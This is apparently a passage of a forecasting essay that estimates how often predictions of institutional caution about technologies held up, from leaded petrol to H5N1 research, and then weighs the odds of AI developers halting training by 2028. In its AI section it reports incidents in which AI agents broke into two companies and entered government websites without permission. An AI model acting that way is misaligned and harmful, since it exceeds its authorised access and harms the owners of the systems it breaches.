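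| July 1974 | Berg and ten colleagues | Assurance | Moratorium on some DNA experiments | Held |
| March 1975 | Soviet Union | Assurance | Non-use: no biological weapons | Failed |
| June 1975 | DuPont | Conditional | Withdrawal of CFCs | Held in part |
| 1976 | Singer and other biologists | Assurance | Self-regulation of laboratories | Held |
| September 1987 | Governments at Montreal | Assurance | Withdrawal of half of CFC production | Held in part |
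| July 1997 | White House | Conditional | Rules if industry fails to protect privacy | Held in part |
| July 1998 | FTC | Conditional | Rules if industry misses a deadline | Held in part |
| July 1998 | Online Privacy Alliance | Assurance | Self-regulation of privacy | Held in part |
| July 1999 | Swindle | Forecast | Rules if industry makes no progress | Failed |
| February 2009 | Zuckerberg | Assurance | Rules: users vote on new terms | Held in part |
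| November 2011 | Zuckerberg | Assurance | Rules: users control their privacy | Failed |
| January 2012 | Flu researchers | Assurance | Moratorium of 60 days | Held |
| January 2013 | Fauci | Assurance | Rules for H5N1 funding within weeks | Held |
| October 2014 | Obama administration | Assurance | Moratorium on funding until a policy is ready | Held |
| December 2017 | US government | Assurance | Rules: extra review of risky grants | Held in part |
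| April 2018 | Zuckerberg | Assurance | Monitoring by more than 20,000 staff | Held |

Nine of the 26 held, eight held in part and nine failed.

A few of these verdicts were judgement calls. Ethyl's president kept his promise, but the safety rules came after at least 19 deaths. The White House's threat led to a law for children but none for adults. The committees of 1926 and the mid-1960s both described what people could do more than what they would do. One of those predictions failed and the other held, so dropping both would barely change the rate.

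The unit of counting matters more. The states at The Hague made one joint promise, so it gets one row. If each country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty got its own row, kept promises would far outnumber all other entries, even though many of those countries never wanted a bomb.

### From a count to a probability

Nine of the 26 predictions held, so the simplest estimate is 35 percent. Simple shares can mislead in small samples, though. If there had been only three predictions and all had failed, this method would put the chance of the next one holding at zero.

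In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If *s* out of *n* predictions held, the chance that the next one will hold is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After three failures, the rule gives a probability of one in five instead of zero. For the 26 predictions, it gives (9 + 1) / (26 + 2), or about 36 percent. If the eight that partly held also count as successes, it gives (17 + 1) / (26 + 2), or about 64 percent.

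The rule assumes that the forecaster considers every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely before looking at any cases, and that each prediction has the same chance of holding, whatever happened to the others. Under these assumptions, there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 19 and 54 percent if only predictions that held in full count, and between 46 and 81 percent if partial successes count too.

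Anyone relying on caution to arrive in time and to last needs the lower figure. The higher one is useful for estimating whether institutions will do at least some of what somebody predicted, possibly too late.

Changing one verdict moves either estimate by about 3.6 percentage points. For example, Zuckerberg made his 2018 staffing promise after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so a strict reading of the timing question would change its verdict to "held in part" and lower the 36 percent estimate to 32 percent. If the 2014 funding pause also held only in part, because the NIH kept paying for work in Wuhan, the estimate falls to 29 percent.

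Laplace illustrated his rule with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that someone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. A forecaster who knows something about a particular company or government should likewise adjust the 36 percent estimate.

### Shared causes and easy promises

The 26 predictions are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than these ranges. Penrose-Fitzgerald and Henderson wrote in the same issue of a magazine, and the same German campaign proved both wrong. Four predictions concern leaded petrol, and Zuckerberg made another three.

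The chance of success also seems to have changed over time. Six of the eight predictions made before 1945 failed, compared with three of the 18 made since. Institutions may have become more careful, as Pinker's accident statistics suggest. But minor promises are easier to keep, and they are also easier to find from recent decades, since few people in 1925 would have recorded something like a staffing target.

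Counting only the first prediction for each technology removes most of the overlap. This leaves nine predictions if gas, submarines and biological weapons count as separate technologies. Three held (nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research), two held in part (CFCs and internet privacy), and four failed (gas, submarines, leaded petrol and biological weapons).

| Predictions counted | Held in full (95% range) | Held in full or in part (95% range) |
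|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 36% (19–54%) | 64% (46–81%) |
| The 18 made since 1945 | 45% (24–67%) | 80% (60–94%) |
| The first for each of nine technologies | 36% (12–65%) | 55% (26–81%) |

The estimates in the first and last rows are similar, but with only nine technologies, the ranges are too wide to rule out much.

Nineteen of the 26 predictions were assurances or conditional commitments from people with an interest in being believed. Seven of these held, eight held in part and four failed. Of the seven forecasts about other people's conduct, two held and five failed. The assurances and commitments may have done better, despite the incentive to exaggerate, because the people who made them could choose promises that were easy to keep, which outside forecasters cannot do. The flu researchers had already made their viruses when they offered to pause, and Zuckerberg promised to hire people, which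 a rich company can always do.

The difference may also be due to chance, because the five failed forecasts came from only three episodes. Still, a high rate of kept promises is poor evidence of safety when the promises are small. None of the four conditional commitments, which required more of the people who made them, held in full.

### Quiet restraint and remembered disasters

Historians study Kehoe's promise because leaded petrol went on to poison people. If a firm promised in 1925 to test a new varnish, then tested it and dropped it, probably nobody has written about it. A collection of well-known predictions therefore probably contains too many failures.

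Maas makes a similar argument about restraint in his Verfassungsblog essay. One of his examples is a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Even when a record survives, people often explain the restraint away. They assume the technology would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from rational self-interest, and better than people often expected at the time.

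One objection is that many abandoned technologies were bad investments, so giving them up took no caution. Maas accepts this for some of his cases. American nuclear power is a good example. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that in September 1974 American utilities had 191 nuclear plants planned or under construction, and had already delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Public opposition was only part of the reason for these delays and cancellations, which came more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

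In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) has a related doubt about whether the three cases AI Impacts investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials) show strong resistance to temptation. His main reason is that although the total value at stake was hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, the temptation for any one actor may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. But he also points out that some of the gains would have gone to the people deciding. Drug companies, for instance, spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so they had a reason to want faster ones.

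Both sides are right about some technologies, and only a case-by-case study of motives could show which explanation is more common. But they disagree about how often people hold back, not how often predictions of caution come true, so forgotten cases of restraint affect the 36 percent figure only if somebody had predicted the restraint.

Forgotten predictions could change the estimate substantially, as a rough calculation shows. If the table omits nine predictions that held, as many as it records, the true count is 18 out of 35, and Laplace's rule gives 51 percent. If it instead omits nine that failed, the rule gives 27 percent. Hidden failures are quite plausible, since those who break promises often conceal it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

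### Collections with other selection rules

Several groups have collected cases of caution or recklessness, and their findings depend heavily on how they chose the cases. AI Impacts looks only for cases in which someone resisted a temptation, and finds them by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work. Every case on its list is therefore a success, so the list can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is. The list can also make restraint look smoother than it was. For example, it includes CFCs as a plausible case from 1985 onwards, which leaves out the first eleven years after the chemists' warning.

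The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has nearly the opposite bias. It is the second volume of a project meant to show how damaging it is to neglect precaution, and it adds 20 case studies, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. In most of the two volumes' cases, including leaded petrol, somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it. The agency's editors asked contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This protects against hindsight when judging a case, but hindsight can still affect which cases are chosen.

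A third collection started from good outcomes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophes in the United States. They had expected to find that the country had managed the risks badly. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, they reported "a surprisingly intelligent process", according to Lowrance in *And Grappling With Its Risks*. They may have been right, but a study of disasters that did not happen will tend to make regulators look good.

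The European agency's editors noticed that their first volume, published in 2001, contained no false alarms. They had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

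| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government took regulatory action | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms all occurred in the United States. In 1976 the government vaccinated about 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people. It was slow to approve irradiated food. And in 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before.

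The four false alarms make up about 5 percent of the 88 cases, but counting all 88 treats unsettled cases as if regulators had been right. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm. Even this share may be too low. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for classifying highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions about exposure as measurements. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

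Allan Mazur of Syracuse University found many more false alarms. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book, and checked what scientists had learned since. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42 percent) were not. Mazur scored warnings whether or not a government acted, so his figure is not directly comparable with Hansen and Tickner's. But his selection method was better, because he took his cases from Lawless's book and could not choose them to suit what scientists later found.

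Studies of false alarms measure whether caution was necessary, not whether anyone was cautious, but Hansen and Tickner's 11 cases without regulation are relevant to both questions. People forget some past restraint, as Maas argues, but they also remember restraint that never happened. For example, health agencies never stopped recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small 1998 study suggested a link with autism, yet critics cited the vaccine as an example of excessive precaution.

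### A random sample of risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, used the best selection rule of any of these collections. They combined 374 published lists of risks, merged duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers separately judged whether European or American rules on each risk were stricter, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3. They then discussed disagreements until they agreed on a score.

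A score of +1 meant Europe was stricter, and −1 meant the United States was. The average, weighted by confidence, was 0.04, too close to zero to show a difference. The most common pattern, in 33 of the 100 risks, was no difference in any year, though for 12 of those 33 the researchers had found no information about rules in either place.

The political scientist David Vogel, who studied prominent cases, had argued instead that the United States was more cautious than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe then overtook it. Only five of the 100 risks in the random sample followed that pattern. According to *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), both sides attribute the disagreement mainly to how they chose their cases. The 26 predictions in the table also come from prominent cases, so they could mislead in the same way.

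The random sample cannot provide a figure to replace the 36 percent. Hammitt and colleagues compared two governments with each other, so a danger that both ignored scored zero. They recorded when rules became law but did not check whether anyone enforced them or whether they came before the harm.

Their study also shows how hard it is to score caution consistently. The two researchers' weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, more than the 0.06 shift towards European caution that the team found between the early 1970s and the early 2000s. The scores differed partly because, when the researchers knew the American rules but could not find European ones they believed existed, one scored a tie and the other scored the United States as stricter. The team also warned that its apparent trend might exist only because recent rules are easier to find, which is a reason to be wary of the improvement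 since 1945 in the 26 predictions.

### The score of the opposite forecasts

Forecasts that nobody would hold back were about as unreliable. Fourteen of those made about technologies other than AI have a verdict, counting Kennedy's warning of 1963 and the McNamara study behind it as one. Five held:

- Fisher's and Bullen's forecasts about submarines
- Hamilton's forecast that vigilance over leaded petrol would not last
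- the Franck committee's forecast of a nuclear arms race
- the American analysts' forecast in 1957 that more countries would get the bomb

Nine failed:

- the expectation of mass gas attacks in Europe
- Kennedy's two forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons
- Snow's forecast that some of the bombs would go off within ten years
- the Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 projection for nuclear power
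- the doubts about whether biologists would observe the moratorium of 1974
- the expectation that companies would ignore the recombinant DNA guidelines
- the two announced plans to clone a human, by Seed and by Antinori and Zavos

Laplace's rule gives (5 + 1) / (14 + 2), or about 38 percent, with a range of 16 to 62 percent. Anyone who believed either kind of forecast would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

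The two scores are fairly consistent. If institutions are at least partly cautious about 64 percent of the time, forecasts of no caution should come true about 36 percent of the time. But the close match is partly luck, because the samples are small and cover different technologies. Some of the nine forecasts failed mainly for reasons other than caution. The nuclear power projection failed more because demand for electricity grew slowly than because of caution, and biology was much of the reason the cloners' forecasts failed. Without those three forecasts, the estimate rises to 46 percent.

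### What a sound dataset would need

For a better estimate, researchers would choose a list of technologies before looking at what happened to any of them. They could draw the list from old lists of risks, like those that Hammitt and colleagues combined, or from patents or newspaper reports from randomly chosen years. The list has to include technologies that never caught on and ones that turned out to be harmless.

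The researchers would then need to search the same kinds of records for every technology, such as legislative hearings, company reports and trade magazines, and collect every prediction about caution in either direction. This would find the dull promises that people kept as well as the notorious ones they broke. The researchers should also record when they find no predictions for a technology, because people may be more likely to give assurances when they are already under suspicion.

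One group should score the predictions and another the outcomes, because someone who knows that a company promised to be careful may judge its later conduct more harshly or more kindly. At least two people should score each outcome, follow written rules for missing information, and record how confident they are. They should also note how much an institution would have had to give up to keep its promise, so that meeting a staffing target counts for less than abandoning a weapon. They also need to find out what institutions actually did, which takes much longer than looking up when a rule became law.

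If the true rate is near 36 percent, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 90 independent predictions. Predictions about the same technology tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample would have to cover dozens of technologies. Hammitt and colleagues needed about two years to cover 100 risks, and they did not check enforcement. They had one full-time researcher and six part-time assistants in the first year, and two full-time researchers in the second.

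## What went with restraint, and how AI compares

The 36 percent rate for predictions of caution averages very different cases. A forecaster should use a higher figure for AI if it resembles the cases where those predictions held up, and a lower one if it resembles the cases where they failed. Eight features are common explanations for restraint, and each has at least one clear exception.

| Feature | A case that fits | An exception |
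|---|---|---|
| Few actors | The small field of recombinant DNA paused in 1974 | One company sold most of America's lead additive and kept selling |
| Control of funding | Biologists followed the NIH's guidelines | The NIH sent only three pathogen projects to special review in five years |
| Substitutes | CFC makers had replacements to sell | Alcohol and benzol also stopped engine knock |
| Low cost of waiting | Flu researchers paused after making their viruses | Nobody monitored the public's exposure to lead, which would have cost little |
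| Visible harm | Governments agreed to cut CFCs after the ozone hole appeared | Biologists paused before any harm |
| Weak rivalry | Biologists who waited risked only losing a race to publish | Enemies kept their pledges on gas in the Second World War |
| Checks on compliance | Scientists caught the CFC-11 breach by measuring the air | Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 |
| Burden of proof on the maker | Biologists stopped until they understood the hazards better | DuPont demanded evidence of harm but did give up CFCs |

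The explanation that best fits the record is that people held back when they had little to lose by waiting. This was true in every case where a prediction held in full. The biologists of 1974 had no products to withdraw, and most countries that did without the bomb had an ally or no serious enemy. But even an easy precaution needs somebody who wants it, as the missing research on lead shows. The explanation also partly reflects hindsight, because sacrifices tend to look small once someone has made them.

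How rivalry affects restraint depends on what happens to whoever uses the technology first. Fear of retaliation helped keep countries to their pledges not to use gas, but no similar fear restrained Germany's use of submarines in 1915.

Nobody can separate these features statistically. Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, and the record covers only nine technologies.

### What AI Impacts learned from three cases

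In 2023 AI Impacts drew lessons from its studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. It put most weight on social norms, especially when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that violated medical ethics by infecting volunteers would risk much more than a fine, since other researchers might refuse to deal with it.

Scientists have a lot of influence over such norms while a field is young. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Regulators lean towards refusal because they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. Limits on using a technology can also slow its development, as happened with nuclear power.

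These lessons are plausible, but three cases give them very little support, particularly as AI Impacts chose all three because somebody had held back. We can't tell whether strong norms were also present when nobody held back unless we look at cases where restraint failed. Leaded petrol is one, because local bans and public alarm in 1924 did not keep it off the market for long. The post also warns that it sounds more confident than its author was.

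Maas's Verfassungsblog essay reports that for centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, in part because people wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also names three things that seem to have helped actors hold back on their own: a long wait for an uncertain payoff with nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. He judged in 2022 that AI had these features only weakly or not at all. AI now clearly lacks the first, since each generation of models earns money that helps pay for the next.

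### AI in late 2026

The leading American AI developers are few enough to agree in a day. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace. Within nine hours Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown that year, had all endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But the four men had not agreed on what "slow" meant, and no Chinese company joined them.

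Waiting would be expensive. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that about 40 percent of the stock market's value, and with it a third of American wealth, depended on expectations about AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. By comparison, Thomas Midgley hoped to make $36 million a year from leaded petrol. Some companies have nevertheless accepted real costs. For example, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

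Anthropic's own choices give a rough idea of how much restraint a company will accept alone. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). So the company is willing to wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to wait too.

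That is what one would expect from a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but each loses by slowing down alone. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describe their situation similarly. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

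China is the usual reason for not going further. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, those countries will pull ahead. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going, a six-month halt would use up at least half of that lead, and perhaps all.

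Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the lead look shorter still. In October Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anthropic has since released a newer model, and the American companies' unreleased models are stronger than their public ones, so the real lead is probably longer than these scores suggest. But nobody can withdraw a model after people have downloaded it, a problem the makers of CFCs and leaded petrol did not have.

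Governments have strong leverage over AI through chips. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised processors, which only a few companies can make, and the United States restricts their export to China. Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking an agreement on safety. Washington has also used export controls on finished models, as it did with Anthropic in June. AI Impacts expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems needed large, easily tracked facilities, and so far they have needed them.

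Checking what happens inside those facilities is harder. AI Impacts points out that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. This difficulty is the best argument for the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. But an evaluator in San Francisco can't verify what a laboratory in Beijing is doing, so a halt that included China would also need another way to check compliance.

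The harm from AI has been visible but mild. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was moving resources to safety. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after agents had entered government websites without permission, and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

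OpenAI paused twice in one summer over incidents in which nobody was hurt, whereas Ethyl stopped selling its lead additive only after at least 19 deaths. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, and the public may not stay alarmed by break-ins. In Huamani and Chan (2026), *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, remarked that people tolerate serious AI failures but not airline crashes.

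The burden of proof is moving to developers, at least on paper. OpenAI now proposes that developers show their safeguards work before they build more capable systems. But it said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision with OpenAI. Its safety policy has the same weakness. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the risk level it calls "critical", and several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have reached it. When Nolan wrote in late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

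Compared with the earlier cases, AI has few leading developers, a physical input that governments can control, and early warnings that its makers have taken fairly seriously. But AI developers would give up far more by waiting than the biologists did, the rivals include two great powers, and a company that goes ahead faces no automatic retaliation. How much developers give up by waiting is the factor that best fits the record, so the figure for AI should probably be lower than 36 percent for restraint that requires a large sacrifice. It may be higher for less demanding kinds of caution, such as testing and reporting.

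### The argument from history

An optimist might argue from the historical record like this:

1. Institutions were at least partly careful in most of the cases where somebody predicted it.
2. AI resembles those cases in the features that made people careful.
3. Institutions will therefore probably be at least partly careful with AI.
4. That much care will be enough to prevent a disaster.

The first step relies on a small and uneven sample, but it is the least controversial. The claim that AI resembles the earlier cases faces several objections, which do not all support the same conclusion.

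One argument that restraint is less likely with AI is that AI is more tempting than any earlier technology. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that opponents of new technology rarely win when many more people stand to gain. A monk in Venice asked for a ban on printing in the 1470s and was ignored. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in the 1810s, never had more than a few thousand active members in an industry that employed up to a million people. But both cases involved people trying to stop others from using a machine. Restraint, where the machine's owner holds back, has a better record. The article also predicts bigger barriers for AI than for most technologies, since AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have more political influence than weavers had.

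AI may also frighten the institutions that control it more than past technologies did. British planners in 1944 worried mainly about gas falling on London, and fear for oneself seems to lead to more restraint than concern for strangers. Amodei thinks that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet. A company that believes this has a selfish reason to be careful. But fear of losing to China discourages caution, and for a government that fear may be stronger.

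Caution toward AI is also hard to predict because AI is many technologies. The United States banned CFCs from spray cans nine years before governments agreed to cut total production, and caution toward AI will probably be uneven in a similar way. A hospital might refuse to let an AI prescribe drugs in the same month that a laboratory trains the most capable model yet. A forecast therefore has to specify the system and the kind of caution.

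The strongest reason to expect better of AI is that its developers warn about it themselves, whereas Ethyl's and DuPont's executives spent years denying that their products were dangerous. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The closest precedent is recombinant DNA, where the people who warned of the danger also stopped work.

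David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspects a different motive. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. That was a fair test, and both companies have since done some of what he asked, but Sacks still called Amodei's plan regulatory capture in December. A company can sincerely fear its product and also benefit from rules that slow its competitors, so what it gives up is better evidence of its motives than its warnings are.

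The level of caution that institutions showed toward earlier technologies may not be enough for AI. AI Impacts makes this point by comparing AI with nuclear waste. Two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so late or partial caution still prevents much of the harm, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that very small risks would require many years of slowdown. That is far more than the American lead allows, so it would take an agreement with China. Nobody knows how long the safety research will take. But if Lifland is even roughly right, a record of being partly careful most of the time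 is little reason to expect enough caution with AI.

### Will the leading developers halt for six months?

These considerations are easier to weigh with a specific forecast, such as whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI will all stop training models more capable than their best ones, for at least six months, before the end of 2028. The halt could be voluntary or ordered. It would have to begin by early July 2028, about 19 months from December 2026.

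It would be a mistake to start from 36 percent. That rate describes predictions of caution, most of which asked for much less, and none of the four companies has promised such a halt. It is better to split the question in two:

P(joint halt) = P(somebody calls it and all four stop) × P(they keep to it for six months, once called)

The pauses in recombinant DNA and H5N1 bird flu research are evidence only about the second factor, whether a halt lasts more than six months once scientists call it. They are in the record because scientists called a halt, so we can't use them to estimate how often scientists in a similar position didn't. Both halts lasted more than six months, and for two successes out of two, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75 percent.

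This is probably too high for AI, because the biologists had no customers or shareholders. An example involving more competition is the halt in nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. It lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union broke it. Large nuclear tests are easier to detect than training runs, but the case suggests that bitter rivals can maintain a halt for six months.

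There is no useful count for the first factor, only reasons on each side. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and he and Altman both distinguish pacing from stopping. Some kinds of agreement between competitors would need the government's help to be legal, and President Trump has opposed a slowdown. But in a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked all the leading laboratories to agree on a joint pacing framework. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause by law, and Lifland's group wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. An incident worse than the one at Hugging Face could quickly bring them more support.

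The inputs below are illustrative, not estimated from data. The low values apply if the companies keep to short, separate delays and a joint halt would be fragile. The high values apply if there is a serious incident, a more willing government and good verification.

| | 40% chance that they keep to it | 75% chance that they keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance that it is called | 0.8% | 1.5% |
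| 20% chance that it is called | 8% | 15% |

Raising the first factor from its low to its high value multiplies the result by ten, while the same change in the second less than doubles it. History is most informative about the second factor, which has the smaller effect on the forecast. The two factors are also connected, because a vague voluntary halt would be easier to call than one with inspectors, but harder to keep.

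Public forecasts on related questions have moved a great deal. In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), a question that opened on the website Metaculus in March 2024, forecasters gave a 2.5 percent chance that any of the three would announce a pause in all its large training runs before 2026. They gave a 10 percent chance that at least three leading laboratories would issue a joint statement by the same date committing to limit their models' capabilities, and Metaculus later resolved that question as "No". On 10 October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November.

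The 40 percent was for one company and a pause of any length, so it can't be applied to four companies and six months. The joint statement is closer to the question here, although signing a statement is much easier than stopping. Its 10 percent falls within the range in the table, but it dates from before the break-ins, when hardly any head of a leading laboratory was asking for a slower pace.
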